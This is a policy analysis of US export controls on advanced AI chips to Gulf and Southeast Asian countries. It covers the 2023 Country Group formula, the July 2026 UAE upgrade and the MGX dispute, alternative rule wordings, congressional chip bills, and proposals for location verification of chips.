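Security is part of the argument, because an AI developer that runs its best model in Abu Dhabi has to protect the model's weights there, and someone could copy them without stealing any chips. Leber and colleagues warn that the US government now has less visibility into, and legal authority over, Gulf data centers. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE's help with Iran doesn't show that it can "keep a data center secure", according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

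The October 2023 rule shows little sign of this purpose, because it treated large and small orders alike. The informal slowdown of large orders in 2024 is stronger evidence of it. The AI Diffusion Rule is the strongest evidence, because it set quotas for countries and limited the share of their computing power that even approved American cloud companies could put in any one country. That last limit would be odd in a rule concerned only with diversion, because owning more chips doesn't make Microsoft more likely to smuggle them.

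The Trump administration dropped the caps, but some of the concern behind them remained. BIS wrote that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout". The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to BIS, the UAE has committed to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The policy no longer limits how much computing power the UAE can have, as long as the UAE also funds some in the United States.

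A rule with this purpose would target the Gulf as a location, so it would also apply to American companies that want to build there. Its supporters could trust the Emirati government and still want most of the data centers to be in the United States.

### Iran and missiles

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar all came under the chip requirement because they were on D:4, the missile technology list, so BIS may have been worried about missiles. The 2023 license exception excluded military buyers, which gives this idea some support.

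The July 2026 rule shows that BIS's concern about AI chips in the UAE was not mainly the country's missile programs. The rule took the UAE off the missile list and lifted restrictions on exports for certain Emirati missile and drone programs. If the chip requirement had existed because of missiles, it should have ended at the same time for everyone in the country. Instead, BIS rewrote part of the regulation to keep the requirement for companies it had not approved.

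Iran is a separate concern, since chips and drone parts can reach it through neighboring countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) adds 29 entries. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, BIS accused those listed of supplying Iran with drone parts and electronics, or of links to an illicit procurement network. Nineteen entries were in China, nine in Turkey and one in the UAE. One set of listings can't show the whole trade, but if BIS had chosen countries for the chip requirement by their role in supplying Iran, Turkey would have been an obvious candidate, and most Turkish buyers need no license.

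By 2026 Iran had become a reason to relax the controls on the UAE.

### The reasons BIS gave in July 2026

In the preamble to the July rule, BIS began with the two countries' long cooperation against Iran and its allies, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign of strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. It then described the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. (That figure probably counts promises. In March 2025 the White House announced an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years.)

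Fighting Iran and buying American aircraft are reasons to reward the UAE, but they don't make a server in Abu Dhabi any less likely to reach China, because traders in the country could still resell chips.

BIS also addressed diversion. It called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and said that BIS keeps an export control officer there and works with local authorities against illicit buyers. It gave no figures for diversion and did not say what had improved since 2023. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House had said of the May 2025 agreement that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". The public can't easily check either claim, because the government hasn't published the measures in detail.

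The Bureau of Industry and Security put the military relationship first in its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It said the upgrade to the UAE's export control classification was "in recognition of" the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, also pointed to the overall relationship, citing defense ties, decades of trust and a US trade surplus of $23.8 billion (Ata, 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*).

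### Was it a bargain?

Emirati officials seem to have treated chip access as something to negotiate. The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years and approached the White House directly after the strikes on Iran began. They pointed to India, which gained trade benefits after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. Emirati officials have also indicated that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors.

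The wording of the July rule is what one would expect from a bargain, because it gives G42 a deadline for becoming an American company and leaves other approvals to officials' discretion.

The benefit to the United States is less clear. Leber and colleagues found no new Emirati security commitments and "no visible concessions" on relations with China or Russia. They suggest other motives. The administration may regard the UAE as a higher-ranking partner, or it may want to strengthen its influence there while relations with Israel are strained. They also note that people close to Trump have benefited from Emirati connections. They think the administration gave up control over computing power, a valuable source of leverage, for very little.

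A defender could reply that the UAE had already done its part by helping in a war. The rule would then be more a reward than a bargain, though a reward can also encourage Saudi Arabia or Qatar to help next time.

Another defense of loosening the controls rests on competition with China. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University describes Trump's approach as a gamble that American companies will gain enough by competing with Chinese rivals in the Gulf to offset the greater risk of diversion. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned in 2024 that an overly protective policy could drive Gulf states toward US adversaries. Competition with China can thus justify either keeping the controls or removing them, so an official's statement that a Gulf policy is "about China" is little help in predicting what the policy will be.

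None of this shows that BIS created the requirement in 2023 to bargain. When a government restricts chips for security reasons, other countries soon offer concessions to get them, so the leverage may have been a side effect that officials learned to use.

### The dispute over MGX

Warren alleges a different kind of exchange. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she called the July rule a "corrupt deal". She said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family, and that Trump made $263 million from the sale.

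MGX used a World Liberty stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The July rule then provided for favorable review of license applications involving MGX.

The White House denied any conflict of interest, and the Commerce Department defended the upgrade, citing the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. At a House hearing a few days after the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler declined to say whether he had discussed the chip controls with Steve Witkoff, a Trump envoy whose family also has ties to World Liberty.

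The order of events fits Warren's suspicion and the official account equally well, because the 2025 investment and the war both came before the 2026 exemption. The report on MGX notes that the rule contains no evidence that the financial dealings influenced BIS. That is little evidence either way, since no official would put such a motive in the Federal Register.

The sentence about MGX is odd, however, because BIS gave no reason for it, and its reasons for the rest of the rule don't explain why it would mention one investment company. But if BIS wanted to favor MGX, it could have exempted the company from licenses along with G42.

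Some of Warren's criticism doesn't depend on the corruption charge. In her letter, she asks what analysis BIS did before it added to A:5 a country that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. She gets one detail wrong, because G42's exemption covers AI chips and related items but not the other sensitive technology she mentions.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these purposes can coexist. An official who worries about smuggling will usually worry about Chinese tenants too, and both concerns make China the target. Rewarding the UAE for its help against Iran is compatible with asking it for investment. The main conflict is between keeping the largest sites in the United States and using chips to attract Gulf money, because Gulf investors mostly want large sites of their own. The 2025 and 2026 agreements tried to serve both aims by pairing construction in Abu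 Dhabi with investment in the United States.

The most useful evidence may be in documents the public hasn't seen. In a letter, the office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked whether the White House had requested the UAE's reclassification and whether the State, Energy and Defense Departments had agreed to it. If staff found in their assessments that diversion through the UAE had fallen, the official account would be much stronger. If they found a serious and continuing risk, as Politico's sources suggest, officials lifted the requirement for other reasons.

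Future decisions will also help:

- **G42's deadline.** If BIS renews the approval in April 2027 although G42 has not become an American company, the ownership condition was probably not very important. If BIS lets it lapse, the condition was more than decoration.
- **A request from Saudi Arabia.** Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and others to seek similar treatment. An upgrade that followed better Saudi export controls would point to diversion as the main concern. One that followed a large investment pledge, with no change in those controls, would look like a bargain.
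- **Very large American orders.** Suppose Microsoft asks to install 200,000 chips in Riyadh, with no Chinese customers and strict security. A refusal would be hard to explain by diversion or by Chinese access, and would suggest that officials still want the biggest sites at home.
- **Smuggling after November 2026.** Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore now need licenses too. If court cases begin to name companies in Dubai or Doha, BIS's original worry about the Gulf will look better founded than the public record has made it so far.

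## How should a chip rule be worded so that its reach matches its purpose?

If the purpose is to keep AI chips from Chinese developers, BIS can cover those companies directly with a headquarters test and a control on remote access. It needs a country list only to prevent diversion, and that list should contain places where BIS has evidence of diversion. The formula BIS adopted in 2023 and restored in November 2026 relies on lists that BIS keeps for other reasons. That formula covers Oman because of missile concerns, and it left out Malaysia for three years.

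A list based on evidence would have its own weakness. Evidence takes time to collect, and smugglers can use that time.

### Eight ways to write the rule

BIS has used all eight wordings below since 2022. The assessments assume the rule is meant to keep chips from Chinese AI developers. A government that mainly wanted to bargain with the Gulf would rate some of the wordings differently.

| Wording | Whom it wrongly covers | Whom it misses | How to evade it |
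|---|---|---|---|
| Named country | Harmless buyers there, such as a hospital in Shanghai | Chinese companies' offices abroad | Order through another country |
| Borrowed Country Group | Countries on the list for unrelated reasons, such as Oman | Routes outside the list, such as Malaysia before November 2026 | Order through an unlisted country |
| Headquarters test | Harmless branches abroad | Front companies with local owners on paper | Hide the real owner |
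| End-use test | Few buyers, if the definition is good | Uses the seller has no reason to suspect | Lie about the use, or change it later |
| Quantity threshold | Large customers with harmless projects | Customers just below the line | Split the order |
| List of approved companies | Sound companies that BIS has not yet approved | Approved companies that change their conduct | Win approval, then break the terms |
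| Power to add countries | Nobody until officials use it | Routes that officials have not found | Move on before they act |
| Private letter | The recipient's harmless customers | Customers of the recipient's competitors | Buy from another seller |

The same choices also differ in what they cost and in how easily outsiders can check them.

| Wording | Compliance cost | Diplomatic signal | Openness to review |
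|---|---|---|---|
| Named country | Low | An open accusation | High |
| Borrowed Country Group | Low per check, but many licenses | Milder toward the target, puzzling to everyone else | The text is public, but the reasons for listing concern other goods |
| Headquarters test | High, because sellers must trace owners | Aimed at companies more than places | Moderate, because BIS has not defined the key terms |
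| End-use test | High, because sellers must question customers | Mild | Low, because it depends on what each seller knew |
| Quantity threshold | Low, once the seller knows the customer | Neutral | High, if BIS explains the number |
| List of approved companies | High for applicants, low for their suppliers | A favor to some and a snub to others | The list is public, the reasons often aren't |
| Power to add countries | Low at first, but hard to plan around | A warning to every unlisted country | Low without published criteria |
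| Private letter | Low for everyone but the recipient | None until it leaks | Very low |

BIS combines these forms because each covers some of the others' gaps. A rule that named only China would miss Alibaba's office in Riyadh, which the headquarters test covers. The headquarters test would miss a front company in Kuala Lumpur, but a license requirement for Malaysia would give BIS a chance to notice it. Combining the forms also raises compliance costs, since a seller has to run every check on every order.

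### Some hard trade-offs

It is difficult to write a headquarters test that is both clear and hard to evade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never defined "ultimate parent company", which leaves sellers guessing about joint ventures. A percentage would be easier to apply. The affiliates rule that BIS suspended in November 2025 uses 50%. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of three chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defense bill, uses 10% for a narrower purpose. As filed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), it caps the share that owners based in countries of concern could hold of a "trusted United States person", an American company with easier access to chips abroad. But investors can keep their stakes just below any published threshold, and a Chinese company can control a firm through loans or supply contracts without owning any of it.

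End-use tests describe the government's concern most exactly, but they are the hardest to check. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so someone has to tell them apart from other AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The data came from cooperative settings, and researchers have not systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Detecting training also does not distinguish a recommender system from a language model, because companies train both.

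Thresholds are easy to apply but measure only part of what matters. The limit of 12 million TPP, for example, does not account for how long a customer rents the chips. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings for when the total approaches a limit. Applying this method to remote access would account for rental time. But a customer could still avoid the limit by dividing its work among several providers, a weakness Ansari also notes, unless the providers shared their records.

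A list of approved companies replaces guesses about countries with judgments about buyers, but the government has to make those judgments. BIS has such a list for chip designers. According to the Federal Register, a company must apply, and an interagency End-user Review Committee must approve it. In April 2026, BIS postponed a transitional date in that system days before it arrived. If the government is slow, the list works like a ban on companies still waiting for approval.

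### The cost of a borrowed list

Group D:4 lists countries that raise concerns about missiles. Some countries have both missile programs and chip diversion, but BIS can infer little about diversion from a missile program. A missile program requires engines, guidance systems and a government that wants them, whereas diversion requires a trader, a freight forwarder and customs officers who don't look closely. Most of the alleged chip diversion that Epoch AI has cataloged ran through Southeast Asia, not through the Middle Eastern countries that D:4 brings under the rule.

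Borrowing a country group also ties unrelated goods together. If BIS had required chip licenses for Malaysia in 2024 by adding the country to D:4, Malaysian buyers of aerospace parts would have lost access to license exceptions because of a problem with servers. BIS avoided this in November 2026 by naming Malaysia in the chip clause.

The UAE shows the same difficulty in reverse. BIS wanted to give the country easier access to many goods, but moving it from D:4 to A:5 would also have ended the chip license requirement for every Emirati buyer. BIS added provisions to prevent this, and they created today's doubt about what an unapproved Emirati company needs to buy chips.

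Borrowing the Country Groups formula was defensible as a temporary measure in 2023, because exporters already knew the groups and BIS could act at once without making a finding on each of dozens of countries. Three years later, BIS has had time to collect its own evidence, but it restored the same formula.

### The case for broad wording, and the case for precision

Supporters of broad wording say that a precise rule shows people how to get around it. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 to fall just under the limits. If companies don't know exactly where the limit is, they may stay further from it.

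Vague wording mostly frightens honest companies. An unclear definition of "parent company" may deter a cautious seller with an order from Muscat, but it won't deter a smuggler who invents a buyer in Thailand and knows that the sale is illegal. Drafters can also make precise limits harder to design around. In Mast's text, the ban on the strongest chips starts at a TPP of 21,000 for existing products but at 4,800 for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, so Nvidia could not escape it by designing another chip just under 21,000. Oddly, though, the bill would ban a new chip with less than a third of the H200's TPP while leaving the H200 open to licensing.

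Flexibility is a better argument for imprecise wording, because smuggling routes move and officials may need to respond within days, but BIS can already respond that quickly with precise rules. It made the November 2026 rule effective on the day of publication and asked for comments afterward. It can also stop a particular sale by letter while it prepares a rule.

Vague wording may also cause less offense, because a government that avoids naming China leaves Beijing more room to ignore the measure, but the evidence for this is thin. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that Beijing denounced the three chip bills when lawmakers moved to put them in the defense bill. One of them, AI OVERWATCH, names China, so the reaction shows that open wording draws complaints, but not that vaguer wording would have prevented them. The 2023 rule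 used Country Groups in its main clause but named China in its summary, so it can't have spared Beijing much offense. It also annoyed the Emiratis, one of whom complained to CSIS about the other countries grouped with the UAE in D:4.

The arguments for precision are predictability and accountability. A buyer that knows the rule can plan a data center, and a seller has less reason to refuse legal business. Congress and the public can also ask whether the rule is working. Bureaucracy Times complains that, for the November rule, BIS did not establish how much diversion the new licenses would prevent compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

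Defenders of broad wording are right that BIS can't publish all its evidence, because some may come from intelligence or embarrass a friendly government, but this doesn't justify withholding its criteria. Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, offers a workable model. Its text, filed by Huizenga (2026) in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, requires an unclassified report on ways to detect diversion and allows a classified annex. BIS could likewise publish its criteria and conclusions while keeping its sources secret.

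The better compromise is for the rule to state precisely who needs a license but give officials discretion over who gets one. Exporters could then tell from the text whether they need to apply, and officials could still use their judgment about unusual buyers. This only works if officials cannot leave applications undecided. The rule for the UAE gives the Secretary of Commerce 30 days to answer a company that asks for approval. Ordinary applicants in Riyadh, who can wait months, would benefit from a similar deadline.

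### One clause, redrafted

The current formula requires a license for D:1, D:4 and D:5, except members of A:5 and A:6. A version based on diversion could read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

- **Scope.** A license is required to send advanced computing items to Macau, to a destination in D:5, or to a destination on the Chip Diversion List.
- **Listing.** BIS may list a destination if it publishes a finding that, in the past three years, either (a) items with a combined TPP of at least 1 million passed through it to Macau or D:5 without a required license, or (b) inspectors could not locate more than a fifth of the items delivered there, measured by TPP.
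- **Expiry.** A listing ends after two years unless BIS publishes a new finding.
- **Removal.** The destination's government may apply for earlier removal if it controls reexports of the items and lets BIS inspect them. BIS must answer in writing within 90 days.

One million TPP (total processing performance) is about 63 H100s. The clause drops Country Groups D:1 and D:4, and it also drops the exemption for Country Groups A:5 and A:6, so a close partner could end up on the list.

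An expiry date forces BIS to review the rule. Similarly, under a proposed amendment on chipmaking equipment (US House of Representatives, 2026), agencies would consult allies every year for five years about which equipment warrants control.

On the evidence now public, several countries would probably change places.

| Destination | December 2026 | Redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Syria | License | License, because they are in D:5 |
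| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Jordan, Egypt | License | Probably no license |
| UAE, for companies without approval | Probably a license | Uncertain: officials have warned of diversion, but no documented AI chip case is public |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore | License, except for US companies that meet reporting rules | Probably a license |
| Indonesia, Brazil | License, with the same exception | No license unless BIS publishes evidence |
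| Vietnam | License | Probably a license |
| India | No license | Possibly a license |

India and Vietnam show how much depends on the number in the clause. C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of restricted chips to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. If these were all H100s at an assumed $30,000 each, then

13,400,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 447 chips

447 × 15,830 ≈ 7.1 million TPP

Divided evenly, that is about 2.4 million TPP per country, and all three would qualify. If the clause instead used 12 million TPP, the amount BIS treats as significant for remote access, none would qualify on this evidence alone. The standard of proof matters just as much, because a clause that required convictions might leave out even Malaysia for years. US prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

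Officials would also feel pressure to bend the criteria. Listing India could damage a relationship that matters far more to Washington than a few hundred chips. Publishing the findings would at least let anyone compare India's treatment with Vietnam's and see if officials had bent the criteria.

This wording would create a new loophole, because a country with a clean record would need no license until BIS found evidence against it. In one US case, the defendants allegedly tried to order 750 servers for invented Thai buyers. If a front company in Oman placed the same order, with eight H100s in each server, it would receive 6,000 chips, or about 95 million TPP, before anything appeared on the list. The smugglers could then do the same in another country with a clean record, such as Jordan.

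BIS could narrow the gap by requiring 25 days' notice of large orders to unlisted countries, the same notice period it already used for gaming cards bound for China. If an order looked suspicious, BIS could stop it with an is-informed letter.

A country's clean record may also result from the license requirement itself. BIS could test this by ending the requirement for a few countries and increasing inspections there before ending it for the rest.

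Officials would also lose some leverage under the redraft. They have used Gulf licenses to set conditions on security, staff and customers, and most of those conditions would end. If the government wants to control who runs large data centers, or to keep the largest ones in the United States, it should write a separate clause for that purpose and defend it openly, because the redrafted diversion clause would cover only diversion.

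### Countries of concern in the defense bill

Congress has been writing its own definitions of which countries are covered. As introduced in December 2025, the AI OVERWATCH Act covered China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*. Mast's text of June 2026 names the first five of those countries. It adds any other country that was in D:5 on January 1, 2026, but only if the Secretary of State designates it and publishes a notice. Senate bill S. 4456 contains the same clause.

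The Chip Security Act uses a broader definition. Huizenga's text defines a "destination of concern" as any country under a US arms embargo, plus "any other country determined by the Secretary" of Commerce, and sets no criteria for adding countries.

| Country | AI OVERWATCH Act, June 2026 text | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran | Country of concern | Destination of concern |
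| Lebanon, Iraq | Only if the State Department designates it | Destination of concern |
| Cambodia | Only if the State Department designates it | Only if the Commerce Department adds it |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Malaysia | No, unless Congress changes the law | Only if the Commerce Department adds it |

Of the two, AI OVERWATCH comes closer to naming its target. Its license requirement would cover entities in the listed countries and companies with headquarters or ultimate parents there, so a bank in Beirut would not come under it automatically. (BIS's own rules would still cover the bank.)

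Freezing the list at January 1, 2026 means it would become outdated. Under the bill, the State Department could still designate Cambodia, which left D:5 in February, but could not designate a country that came under an embargo in 2027. However, the freeze would also prevent officials from widening the law by editing a list that exists for other reasons.

The bill defines an "allied country" by who belonged to Country Group A on the same date. Israel and Turkey qualify, but the UAE doesn't, because it joined A:5 only in July. The exclusion need not be a rebuke to the UAE, since the text dates from June 27, before BIS published the upgrade. The definition also has a modest role, because BIS would have to consider extending a new license exemption to certain allied countries but would not have to grant it.

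That exemption could matter more in the Gulf than the definition of a country of concern. A trusted United States person could install chips outside D:5, Hong Kong and Macau without the usual destination license, provided it kept ownership and control of them. Microsoft could equip a data center in Riyadh this way if BIS approved it as a trusted company, but Humain could not. A trusted company would have to keep most of its total computing power in the United States, so one of the bill's open purposes is to keep the largest sites at home.

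The chip measures were close to passing in early December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed them on December 3. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which would further restrict China's access to AI chips. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

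Negotiators may have changed the definitions since June. Faisal describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, to China and other countries of concern. Mast's text has no 18-month period and sets no end date for its ban on the strongest chips.

### Comments on the November 2026 rule

BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, under docket number BIS-2026-0628. Anyone who submits confidential business information must also provide a public version, so outsiders can read at least part of the industry's case.

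Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked data centers. Both are good subjects for comment because operators have facts that BIS may lack, such as how many ordinary customers exceed the threshold.

The country clauses deserve as much attention. BIS invites comments on the rule's "revisions and additions", which should include the restored formula and the five named countries. An American cloud company could ask why it needs a license in Riyadh but only has to file reports in Johor. The Brazilian government could ask what evidence would get Brazil off the list. The rule's summary describes how the Secretary can add a country but not how to remove one.

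Commenters may have to wait for an answer, because BIS also issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule and published its main response a year later. That response extended the chip requirement to dozens more countries, so inviting comments doesn't mean that BIS intends to relax a rule.

### Would location checks allow narrower wording?

Export controls rest on the assumption that someone can detect a chip's diversion after its sale, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do so. A license requirement for all of Saudi Arabia partly substitutes for that missing information. If BIS could tell that a chip was still in Riyadh, it would have less need to approve the sale in advance.

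The Chip Security Act would require some such check on AI chips exported to any foreign country, including Germany and Japan. Huizenga's text accepts several methods, among them on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and location signals. In the last method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

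maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Riyadh sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shanghai, about 7,200 kilometers from Riyadh, would take at least 48 milliseconds. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so to make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Riyadh, the smuggler would have to copy its secret key and have another device in Riyadh answer in its place.

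The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that it could implement them. Foster said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be true, since engineers may be able to build a working check without knowing how well it would resist a determined smuggler. Ansari recommends designing this kind of hardware to reveal tampering, since no design can rule it out.

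Some supporters have always presented the checks as a way to loosen country rules. A 2025 draft of the act, published by the US House of Representatives, says the checks would make "larger shipments" possible for more international partners. The more cautious June 2026 text requires the Commerce Department to report within 210 days of enactment, with any recommendations for more flexibility about destinations, and to issue a final rule within a year. If the bill became law in December 2026, Gulf buyers could expect recommendations around July 2027, but no automatic relief.

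With reliable location checks, BIS could exempt chips bound for D:4 countries as long as the chips kept reporting from the right region. The logistics company in Riyadh that wants 1,000 H100s could then buy them without a license. BIS could also count how many chips had gone missing in a country, which would provide evidence for the redrafted clause, and it could detect a smuggler in Oman sooner.

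Location checks would not replace every license. A chip in Abu Dhabi gives the same location whether an Emirati hospital or a developer in Beijing is using it, so BIS would still need its control on remote access. Checks also reveal diversion only after it has happened. The bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, so officials might learn that 6,000 chips had left Muscat and have no way to turn them off, though they could still block the buyer's next order.

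Chips that stop reporting would be a constant problem. If faults or network changes caused 2% of the 35,000 GB300s that Humain may buy to stop reporting each year, that would be 700 chips. Each has a TPP of about 60,000 at Nvidia's rated speed for 4-bit operations, so together they would have a TPP of about 42 million. A serious theft could easily be hidden among them. Huizenga's text allows companies reasonable time to repair or verify a failed check before they report it. BIS would probably need inspectors in Riyadh to look at the chips that companies couldn't repair or verify.

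The choice of verification method could again favor American companies over foreign ones. The bill accepts regular statements from American companies and their subsidiaries if they keep secure control of the chips. Other companies could offer such statements only if the Commerce Department judged them reliable. Microsoft might therefore satisfy the rule in Riyadh with paperwork, while a Saudi operator in the same city had to install tracking software or admit inspectors. If BIS wants to use these checks to narrow its country rules, it will need to publish what a Gulf company must do to count as reliable.
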